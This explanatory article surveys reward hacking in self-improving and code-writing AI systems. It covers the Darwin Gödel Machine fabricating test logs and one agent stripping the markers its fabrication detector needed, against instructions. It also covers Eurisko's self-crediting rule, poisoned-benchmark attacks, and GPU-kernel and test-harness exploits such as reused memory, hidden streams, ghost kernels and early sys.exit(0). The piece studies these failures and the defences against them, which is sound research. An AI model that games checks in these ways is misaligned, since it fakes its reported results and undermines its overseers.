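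The resulting regret grows in proportion to the budget. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical until the budget runs out, and a learner that has to guess will pick the worse arm in half of those rounds on average.

That adversary must choose its alterations before it knows which arm the learner will draw. A faulty wrapper is closer to a stronger adversary that sees the choice first, because the error occurs only when the loop picks that strategy. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that this stronger adversary adds a loss proportional to K times its budget when the learner knows the budget. Their bound for an unknown budget grows with the square of the budget. The guarantee in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial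 Attacks* (2020) has a similar limit and stops being useful once an unknown budget approaches √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 units of corruption in a million rounds.

The newest result comes from Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Here d numbers describe each action, the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and an adversary can change the weights in every round as well as falsify the result afterwards. Learners in this setting give extra weight to results from actions they rarely try, so the adversary does best to save its budget for those rounds. Di and Gu's algorithm limits that extra weight. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of

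d√T + d × budget

which matches the best that any algorithm can achieve. It has to know the budget in advance, and for large or continuous sets of actions nobody yet has an efficient way to compute it.

A budget suits an attacker who has to pay for every false click, but not a bug that fires every time. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares several measures of total corruption. For an error that may recur in every round, one of these measures multiplies the error's largest size by T, the number of rounds. An error of 0.05 per round comes to 500 over 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million. The bound rises just as fast, so the average loss it permits never shrinks to zero. The faulty wrapper adds a full point on every call, so the corruption totals T over T calls. A bound of T or more is uninformative, because no learner can lose more than one point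 per round.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) extends the approach to tasks with many steps. Its simple bound for a known budget no longer holds if the real corruption is larger than assumed.

Measuring corruption by the share of false records instead of their total size has the same problem. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) shows that if a fraction ε of the samples is corrupt, a robust version of Q-learning has an extra error of order √ε, however large the false values are, and that no method can avoid an error of this order. This is reassuring while ε stays small, but a loop that keeps returning to the faulty wrapper pushes its own ε towards 1.

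Some permanent errors are harmless. Liu and colleagues study a learner whose simplified model of the rewards is wrong by a different amount for each action, and they treat this as a form of corruption. If each action's error is at most a small fraction of its shortfall (how far its reward falls below the best action's), the learner does about as well as it would with a correct model. A bad action whose reward is slightly overestimated still looks bad. The strategy that never runs has a shortfall of 0.6 and an error of 1, so this result does not cover it.

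## A self-rewriting coding agent that believed invented test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that made up a log of passing tests, is partly named after the Gödel machine proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. That machine would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues use test scores instead, and the method depends heavily on where those scores come from. In their main experiment, the scores came from tests outside the agent, and the invented logs did limited harm. In a smaller experiment meant to stop the agent from inventing logs, the scores came from records that the agent's own code wrote, and the agent with the best score had disabled the detector for invented logs.

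### How the agent rewrites itself

The agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays the same throughout. The program starts out simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole, and the agent can rewrite it. A run produces 80 new agents, each in five steps:

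1. The system picks a parent from its archive of working agents, which at first holds only the original.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the official tests and their results, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the suggestion by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that the agent cannot see, and these decide whether its fix works.
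5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. About half of the children did.

To save money, a child first gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks among the best. Even so, one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

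An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 that a childless agent gets for solving a fifth of its tasks. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the system picks the two about equally often.

Over the run, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a second run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Later agents could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing one. The SWE-bench rate reached only 39% when the original agent did all the rewriting, and 23% when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

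### Six tests that never ran

A language model can only write text. To run a command, it writes a request in a format that the surrounding program recognises. The program runs the command and adds the output to the context, the text the model reads before writing more. When the context was very long, Claude sometimes wrote both the request and a made-up result as ordinary prose. The program found no request in the proper format, so it ran nothing, but the made-up result stayed in the context.

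In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the agent was repairing part of Django, a widely used web framework. The invented text gives a test command, six named tests that all end in "ok", and a running time of 0.001 seconds. The agent then explained what each test had verified and said the tests ran so quickly because they only imitated a database program. It concluded that it had fixed the problem and verified the fix.

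Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination, while Sakana AI lists it among cases in which the system "hacked its reward function". Hallucination fits better, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code, so the invented log earned the agent no points. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, since a better reward would not necessarily help a model that loses track of which commands have run.

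Newer models make similar mistakes, partly because of the program that runs them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models gave wrong answers and found fabricated tool use in zero to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs. In 462 of these, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response, and the program accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, made tool calls in 61% of its runs through this program's interface and in 93.5% through the model's built-in one.

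A tool can also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), 14.1% of responses to such failures either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a made-up excuse. Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering cut this rate to 0.87%.

### What the outside tests caught

The invented log misled the agent while it worked on a task but did not determine which agents became parents. Suppose an agent writes a faulty repair, invents a log of six passing tests and stops. The real code then fails the official tests, which lowers the agent's score and its chance of having children. The diagnosing model may also see the invented log beside the real results and suggest a remedy. But it reads only the logs of failed tasks, so it misses invented test results when the repair happens to be correct.

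The rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck. With 200 tasks, chance moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), so picking the best of several dozen agents could inflate the result by several points, but not by thirty. The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original. The best Polyglot agent's improvements carried over less well. That run had used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises, and when Zhang and colleagues switched to either of two Claude models, the agent beat the original by little more than one point.

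External tests can also leak. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that the project's version history still contained the hidden tests and a reference solution for Polyglot-style exercises. The flaw affected both the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, Hyperagents. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found the answers there, though the older models used in the original experiments may never have looked.

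The records that agents kept for their own use were less reliable than the official scores. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to read the code changes from the published runs. It flagged at least one breach of integrity, such as a record that did not match the actual result, in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. About 30% of the breaches were in code that records results. The final best agents still contained 3.5 breaches on average, some of them from the first ten iterations.

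These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues count a breach regardless of its purpose or whether it helped the agent. When they planted edits to test the auditor, it caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A single rewrite can contain many harmless edits, so the chance of a false flag somewhere in it can be higher than 6.3%. The agents also could not change how SWE-bench scored them.

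The published code of the best Polyglot agent has an unintentional recording fault that persisted across versions. An early version counted each "PASS" or "ok" in the test output as a passed test. Some test programs print "not ok" for a failure, so the agent counted such a failure as both a pass and a fail. A later rewrite added better counting methods for several languages but kept the old one as a fallback. The agent used these counts to compare its own attempts, but the benchmark did not use them.

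### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get the system to fix its own tendency to invent tool results. They ran it for 150 iterations with a new score and gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others.

Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code added special marker text to the log beside the tool's name, input and result. A model that imitates earlier log entries can copy the markers too, so the detector searched for them in the model's own prose. A marker there meant the model had mimicked a tool call.

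On each task, an agent earned up to one point for not inventing tool use. If its log showed no invented tool use, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the code could check whether a tool had run. Later versions tried different ways to use that information, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Deletion can keep an invented result from misleading later steps, though it doesn't stop the model from inventing results.

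Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites. The second rewrite replaced the marked log entries with a record containing the same name, input and result but no markers. The detector then had no markers to find, whether or not the model was still inventing results. The agent made this change despite an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone.

A comment in the new code describes the change as a "structured format instead of text markers", and the edit could pass for ordinary cleanup. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, and the score would have been the same either way. In the main experiment, an agent with a perfect score could not become a parent, so if that rule also held here, agent 114 had no descendants. But a developer who picked the best-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114, whose detector no longer worked.

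The agents could not see the detection code while they rewrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code, but give no figures. Hiding the code did not prevent the cheating, because the detector relied on a log that the agent could reformat. According to Sakana AI, the developers caught the problem because the archive keeps a record of every code change.

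### A rule that took credit for other discoveries

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford in the early 1980s, had already found a similar shortcut. It searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as set theory, chip design and wargames. It gave each rule a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which reflected how useful the rule had been and helped the program choose which rules to apply.

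One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, recalls that he examined it excitedly but couldn't see what made it so good. He monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The conjectures themselves may have been sound, but H59, like the strategy that never ran, received credit for work it had not done.

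Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify. (Another rule held that all machine-made rules were terrible and that the program should delete them. Luckily, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.)

Eurisko's best-known results, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, came from an outside test. A fleet of imaginary warships it designed won a national wargame tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, which cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design.

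The Darwin Gödel Machine has a protected core too, since no agent can edit the code that keeps the archive and picks the parents. Zhang and colleagues did this to limit the computing required, and they suggest that future versions might let agents improve that code. They also propose a permanent part that could evaluate the rest and stop it. Agent 114's case shows that such a part would need evidence the agent cannot rewrite.

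*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a newer system designed to keep the two kinds of feedback apart. An agent sees one score while it works on a task, and the system uses a hidden score on other data to choose between agents. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

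Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection, writing fast programs for graphics chips. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The hidden score therefore did not stop agents from exploiting the visible score, which is a common problem. In earlier experiments reported in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents improved the visible score without any real gain in 46.8% of their attempts to optimise programs for contest problems.

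### Tests from an outsider

Protecting the scoring code does not help if an outsider has chosen the tests. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, to hide a backdoor in every new copy of itself. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code would not remove the backdoor. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a poisoned benchmark could have a similar effect on a coding agent that rewrites itself. Their attacker cannot tamper with the agent or its model, and only supplies the tasks and tests that the agent uses to improve.

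Researchers wrote poisoned tasks that an agent could pass only by using an unsafe programming practice. The practice was reasonable within those tasks, but the agents came to use it elsewhere. In two systems, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, every agent that evolved on the poisoned tasks used the unsafe practice in all 30 of its solutions to ordinary tasks that did not require it. Agents that evolved on a harmless version of the benchmark never used it.

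The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to influence. Its standard instructions to the diagnosing model call for general improvements and discourage fixes for particular tasks. The attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions, and then with only one of the three models they tried.

In these experiments, the outsider gained influence by deciding what counted as success. The tests ran, the agents passed them, and everything in the record was accurate, including the scores, so a check for skipped tests or missing tool calls would have found nothing wrong.

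The unsafe practice often persisted after the agents stopped evolving on the poisoned benchmark. After further evolution on harmless tasks, which neither rewarded nor penalised the practice, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine still used it in 28 of 30 solutions, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent used it in all 30. A benchmark designed to penalise the practice reduced the Darwin Gödel Machine's count to 8 of 30.

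The Self-Improving Coding Agent also has three model-based reviewers that check each proposed rewrite, and they let the unsafe instruction through. In one run, the agent identified the instruction as bad security practice and proposed a safer version. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained in the final agent.

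## GPU programs rewarded for speed while doing no work

A GPU is a chip that carries out thousands of small calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a small program that runs on it. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, so faster kernels make language models cheaper to train and run. Few people write them well, so several groups have language models write many kernels and learn from the ones that score best.

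A scoring program usually runs a kernel and a trusted reference on the same random inputs and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. If the outputs match, it times the kernel and the reference. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds scores 3x if the reference takes 6. KernelBench, the standard benchmark, has 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks. Its references use PyTorch, a common neural network library.

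Both measurements of the kernel's work are indirect. A matching output means that the right numbers are in memory, but something other than the kernel may have put them there. The recorded time may be too short because the timer may stop before the work is done.

### An answer left in memory

In February 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, named after CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The company said it produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that does not change the language models' weights. In each round, the models receive up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose four new ones. The system archives good kernels and retrieves them as examples for related tasks. A kernel with a falsely short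 measured time therefore becomes the best example in the prompt.

The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a modest median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. The claimed speedups of 50x or more came from particular operations. A few false results can account for all the highest speedups while barely changing the median.

Outside programmers soon ran the published code. One kernel that Sakana AI had announced as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was actually three times slower, so the announced figure overstated its speed about 450-fold. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat, using a memory flaw in the scoring code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said it had tightened the scoring and would revise its paper.

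*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a trick of this kind as common. Suppose the right answer is a table of a million numbers. The scoring program first runs the reference, which fills the table. The kernel then allocates memory for its own million numbers and gets memory that still holds the reference's answer. It returns that memory without writing anything to it. All million numbers match, and the timer records little more than the time it takes to start a program.

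Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found that a kernel could also pass by calculating only part of the output correctly, because the reference's old answer filled in the rest. A kernel that did a tenth of the work could look up to ten times as fast. They fixed this by running the kernel before the reference, so that the kernel could not get credit for an answer the reference had left behind.

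The search could discard its false entries once somebody found them. But the company had also released more than 17,000 kernels as a verified dataset and suggested others could use it to train models. Anyone who did so before the correction may have trained on the false results too.

### Tasks that need almost no work

Later in 2025, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues again used the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks, this time with a revised system. Its average speedup was 3.13x, but this fell to 1.49x when they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they judged faulty. On those tasks, some kernels had what they call fake speedups of 50 to 120x.

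The paper includes two of these kernels, and in both cases the task is more at fault than the record. The first scored 124x on a task that, near its end, applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Each list in this task holds a single number, so its share is always 1. After one more fixed step, every output is about 0.76 times a constant, whatever the input, and the kernel writes that value directly. Its code still contains loops for the slow calculation that should come first, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, can remove them.

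The second kernel scored 51x at multiplying a table by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The result can be computed by multiplying each row of the table by one number from the diagonal. The reference does the full matrix multiplication instead, which takes about 69 billion multiplications for tables of 4,096 rows and columns, when 17 million would be enough.

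*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 64x speedup on the same task as one of its successes. That is reasonable, because the new program does replace a slow method with a fast one. But the speedup mostly reflects how inefficient the reference was, and a sensible PyTorch program would use the same shortcut. Like the boat that circled for points, these kernels did what the score rewarded. Checking whether the kernel ran would find nothing wrong, so the fix is to design a better task.

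In other tasks, the checker can accept wrong answers. Softmax over 10,000 numbers produces shares that average 0.0001. If the checker tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros would usually pass, even though its output is wrong. Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs were this small or hardly varied, and asked a language model to identify tasks with inefficient reference implementations.

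The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, which makes it harder to pass with a fixed answer. The best speedups on this benchmark were about 2.5x for the forward pass. Some of these kernels had still adapted to the one input size used for timing and lost performance on others.

KernelBench's developers also repaired many tasks. Some had run for only a few millionths of a second, so the time it took to start a kernel hid the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The developers enlarged one of these tasks so that it took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

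### Work hidden from the timer

Li and colleagues trained the language model CUDA-L1 on measured speedups, so a timing error could alter its weights. The error they found arose from how a GPU organises its work. A GPU takes jobs from queues, which CUDA calls streams, and can process several queues at once. KernelBench timed a program by placing one marker in the main queue before the program and another after it.

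During training, the model began writing programs that put their calculations in an extra queue. The chip then reached the closing marker in the main queue almost immediately, while the calculations were still running in the extra queue. The scoring program waited for all the queues to finish before comparing the outputs, so the answers were correct.

Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%). The apparent overall speedup was 18x, although the calculations were no faster. If 18x is a plain average and the other 168 programs averaged 3x, the 82 must have averaged almost 50x.

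The fix makes the timer's closing marker wait for every queue the program has opened. This prevents errors in timing work that does run and have its effect. Li and colleagues report that telling the model not to cheat was not enough, so they had to change the timer itself. The final version of CUDA-L1 achieved an average speedup of 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x.

CUDA-L1 uses each program's score both to adjust the model's weights and to build later prompts. Each of these prompts includes two earlier programs with their scores, selected to favour high scorers, and the model must explain why the better one is faster before writing a new one. A program that scored well only because the timer mismeasured it could therefore change the weights and then reappear in a prompt as an example of good code.

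A false speedup also lowers the advantages of the legitimate programs in its group. If seven legitimate programs have speedups from 0.8x to 1.4x, in steps of 0.1x, and are compared only with one another, the fastest has an advantage of +1.5 and the slowest −1.5. Adding a program that evades the timer and records 18x gives that program an advantage of +2.64 and makes the other seven negative, from −0.32 for the fastest to −0.43 for the slowest. Training then pushes the model away from a real 40% improvement about three-quarters as strongly as from the slowest program.

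To limit such effects, Li and colleagues cap high rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In this example, capping the 18x result using the group's own mean and standard deviation still leaves every honest program below average. Rejecting the fake program would help more, so when a reward jumps sharply, a second model inspects the program, using the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known tricks as reference.

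Two of the other tricks also keep the work out of the measured time. A "lazy" program returns an object that looks like a result but contains only the instructions for calculating it. The calculation happens when the checker examines the object, after the timer has stopped. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub spotted this trick. The remedy is to require the program to return an ordinary table of numbers, stored in memory, before the timer stops.

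A caching program saves an answer under the memory address of its input. When the same address comes up again, it returns the old answer without running the calculation, even if the numbers stored there have changed. This should fail the correctness check, but a few such programs passed because the old and new answers were close enough.

### When only the fakes score

Baronio and colleagues trained a kernel-writing model, Kevin, by giving each correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and each incorrect kernel zero. A copy of the PyTorch reference scores 1.3, since it is correct and runs at the same speed as the original. A genuine kernel that gives the right answer at half PyTorch's speed scores only 0.8.

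The small model used in early experiments seldom wrote a working kernel, and it often found a way to run the PyTorch reference instead. Sometimes it copied the reference code outright. It also wrote a faulty CUDA kernel inside a "try" block, with a fallback to PyTorch if it failed. The kernel failed, PyTorch computed the answer, and the program received the reward for a correct kernel.

A third version defined the CUDA program and then defined another program with the same name that inherited everything from the reference. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the CUDA code never ran.

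Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the group average. When every attempt that didn't hack failed, the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. Their first remedy was to start from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could earn some rewards without hacking.

The second was a set of strict rules that give a program zero if it contains "try", "except" or "pass", or calls PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions. This prevents a program, at least by these methods, from running the reference code instead and getting credit for a kernel that never ran. The rules are crude, since legitimate programs use the same words, but it is hard to dispute whether a program has broken them.

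The rules were needed even with the stronger model. When tasks asked it to combine several operations into one kernel, it sometimes combined the trivial ones and left the computationally intensive one to PyTorch. After training with the rules in place, Kevin solved 82% of the test tasks when given many attempts at each, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, and the average speedup rose from 0.53x to 1.10x.

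### Optimised code that never runs

The problem persisted when the company Makora trained a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of hack, all of which produce correct output.

| Name | What the program does | Does the new kernel run? |
|---|---|---|
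| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard PyTorch operation | There is none |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result | Yes, but it only copies |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | Yes, but it changes nothing |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Yes, but nothing depends on it |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that the program never takes | No |
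| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | No |

Ghost optimisation and the forgotten kernel are unexecuted strategies in the strict sense. In the printed example of ghost optimisation, the program contains an optimised kernel for attention, a computationally intensive step in language models, but uses PyTorch's standard version if a certain component is missing. That component is always missing, so the optimised kernel never runs.

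The scoring program therefore compares PyTorch with itself. The outputs match, so the GPU program gets credit even though its kernel never ran. The kernel could contain any mistake, and basic GRPO would still reinforce it along with the condition that bypasses it.

In the simpler case of the forgotten kernel, the program defines a custom kernel for positional embeddings, which tell a model where each word is in a text, but never calls it. Someone who skimmed the code and checked the output would still find a custom kernel and correct results.

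Such programs can earn a good deal. Tehrani and colleagues give an incorrect program zero and a correct one

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

The reward depends on speedup over PyTorch's automatic optimiser. A program that matches the optimiser gets 0.55, and one that is truly twice as fast gets 0.77. A ghost that falls back on equally fast standard code instead of running its own kernel therefore gets more than two-thirds of the reward for doubling the speed, without the risk that its kernel will fail. Even a correct program that is extremely slow gets about 0.31.

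The first defence is an automatic check that reads the code. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every name it finds, and gives zero reward unless it reaches at least one custom kernel. This catches a forgotten kernel, because no path leads to its name. It would not catch the printed ghost, whose kernel is named in a branch that never runs, because the check doesn't work out which branch the program will take.

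The second defence has to catch that case. GPT-5 checks the program against a list of known hacks and can also report unfamiliar ones. Both defences try to detect code that exists but never runs, and both infer this from the program's text. A more direct test would use a profiler, which records the kernels the chip launches, and refuse credit unless the new kernel appears in the timed runs. That would expose ghosts and forgotten kernels, but an identity kernel would still pass because it does launch.

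Makora's system also saved each program's result and reused it when the model wrote the same program again, even if the comments or layout differed. About 16% of requests reused a saved result, which avoided 227.6 hours of repeated tests over three weeks. But if the first result was wrong, the system would give the same incorrect reward again without retesting the program.

With the defences in place, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in one attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share of tasks on which it beat PyTorch's optimiser rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues partly attribute the smaller gain to a reward that puts little weight on speed.

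### What Nvidia's checks rejected

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of how often newer agents attempt reward hacking. The Nvidia benchmark has 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. When the researchers ran a team of kernel-writing agents on it, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking.

| Method | Rejected | Gap between record and event | Main defence |
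|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | The kernel ran, but did easier work than the record implies | Tighter limits on error |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | The time was false | Checking that the functions are still the originals |
| Hiding work in an extra queue | 100 | The time left out some of the work | Banning extra queues |
| Reusing a saved answer | 67 | The work did not run while the timer was on | Fresh inputs at new memory addresses |
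| Other methods | About 29 | Mostly hidden or skipped work | Counting threads, repeating tests, reading the code |

The true share of hacks could be higher or lower than 14.5%. Some hacks may have gone undetected, and the language model that made part of the judgement may have flagged legitimate programs. Using less precise numbers is also a borderline case. Engineers often do it deliberately, and Lin and colleagues allow it in some cases if the result stays within tight limits.

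One example looks as if it could have been an accident. A CUDA graph is a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. Here, the kernel ran in a different queue from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The first pass did the calculation and left the right answer in memory, which satisfied the correctness check. Every timed replay then did nothing and finished in almost no time. A human programmer could make the same mistake, and the log would look identical.

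The ban on using several queues also excludes some honest programs that use them to run faster. Source code is also hard to review when it contains ready-made machine code disguised as text, as some submissions did. Lin and colleagues therefore have a person examine any program before it becomes the new standard for its task.

### Faster than the chip allows

All of these checks look for a known trick. A different approach is to work out the shortest time in which the chip could possibly do the job. The chip can perform only so many operations a second and move only so much data, so

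shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second)

KernelBench's developers calculate the minimum time an H100, an Nvidia chip, needs to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the two tables and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. If a program's recorded time is below 0.138 milliseconds, either the time is wrong or the program did not do the multiplication.

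A time faster than the hardware allows is evidence that something is wrong with the score, because the hardware limit doesn't depend on the scoring program. A kernel can make the timer misread, fill memory with an old answer or replace the function that reads the clock, but it can't change the number of operations in a matrix multiplication or the top speed of an H100. Like the kitchen in the shower example, the limit provides a check that the fault can't affect. The check doesn't require knowing the trick, so it can catch one that nobody has seen before.

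Lin and colleagues base their score on these limits. A kernel scores 0.5 for matching a strong existing program and 1 for reaching the limit. If the existing program takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A false time of 10 microseconds would score 5, although the maximum should be 1. A loop that learned from this scoring formula alone would favor kernels with such false times. Lin and colleagues instead treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation of the limit.

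They need to inspect both because legitimate programs can also appear to beat the limit. Counting the reference's operations for the diagonal matrix would again give a limit of 0.138 milliseconds, but the shortcut only has to read one large table and write another, which could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds. The calculation therefore has to start from the least work the task requires. Lin and colleagues' software uses only the sizes of the tables, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on the values in them.

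A huge speedup over PyTorch is much weaker evidence. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write three kernels for language models. One was for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each word to a few specialised parts of a model. In early runs, this kernel sometimes recorded speedups of more than 1,000x because the scoring program reused the same input memory and an agent had added a cache of answers. The final kernel's speedup was 93x.

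Another of their kernels reached a 1,101x speedup, apparently without cheating. It selects the 2,048 most relevant words from a text. When the text has no more than 2,048 words, the answer is all of them, so the task takes almost no work and the kernel skips the scoring that the reference still carries out. The speedup alone could not distinguish this kernel from the one with saved answers, so someone had to find out why each was fast.

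The limit also catches only times that are impossibly short. A ghost that runs at PyTorch's normal speed is nowhere near it, and a kernel that hides a third of its work may still stay above it. A loop that learned to avoid impossible times could therefore still collect many that are possible but false.

### Speed inside a complete application

Luo and colleagues also had an outside measurement. On their own chip, the mixture-of-experts kernel was about 1.97 times as fast as FlashInfer, an expert-written library. The organisers of a kernel-writing contest measured 1.71 times, confirming a real but somewhat smaller gain.

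A still broader test installs the kernel where people would use it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, took 31 tasks from changes developers had made to widely used AI software, and put each generated kernel back into the original software. The kernel had to give correct results by itself, and the language model using it had to stay as accurate as before. They also timed the complete system.

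Timing the whole application closes several gaps. A kernel that never runs may pass the small test, but it cannot make the application faster. Work hidden from a kernel's timer still delays the model's reply. A saved answer is little use when each request contains new text. A program could still tamper with the application's clock, but that clock is much further from the program's own code.

Models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 completed only 18.71% of the tasks on average. Accuracy was preserved in 47.65% of cases, and the complete systems ran about as fast as before.

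Part of that last result follows from arithmetic. If a kernel takes up 10% of an application's running time, making it infinitely fast saves only 10%, so a false 100x speedup of the kernel can never become more than a 1.11x speedup of the whole application. But real improvements shrink too. A kernel that is truly 10% faster would shorten the application's running time by less than 1%, which ordinary variation between runs can easily hide.

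## Coding models trained on tests that did not run

Most programming tasks for training language models have a simpler score than GPU kernels, because the program only has to pass its tests. The training software saves the model's program to a file, runs the tests on it, and records a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. If the checker is poorly written, the software can also record a pass when no test has run.

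### A success code with no tests behind it

When a program ends, it passes a number, the exit code, to the software that started it. By convention, 0 means nothing went wrong. A test is typically an assertion, a line such as `assert add(2, 2) == 4`, which stops the program with an error and a nonzero exit code if the statement is false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short teaching example of a reward function based on exit codes. The function runs the tests for up to three seconds and returns 1.0 if the exit code is 0, and 0.0 otherwise. A comment in the code warns that a production system needs much stronger protection.

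The reward function doesn't check how many tests ran. If a training system puts its assertions below the model's program in the same file, and the program ends with `sys.exit(0)`, Python exits and reports success before reaching the assertions.

| Submitted program | Tests that run | Exit code | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Up to the first failure | 1 | 0 |
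| Wrong, with an early exit | None | 0 | 1 |

If every other attempt at a hard task fails without cheating, GRPO reinforces the early exit as strongly as the single faked result in the first section. The early exit also works on every task with the same kind of checker, which is the condition under which Li, Pandey and Chen expected a false success to persist.

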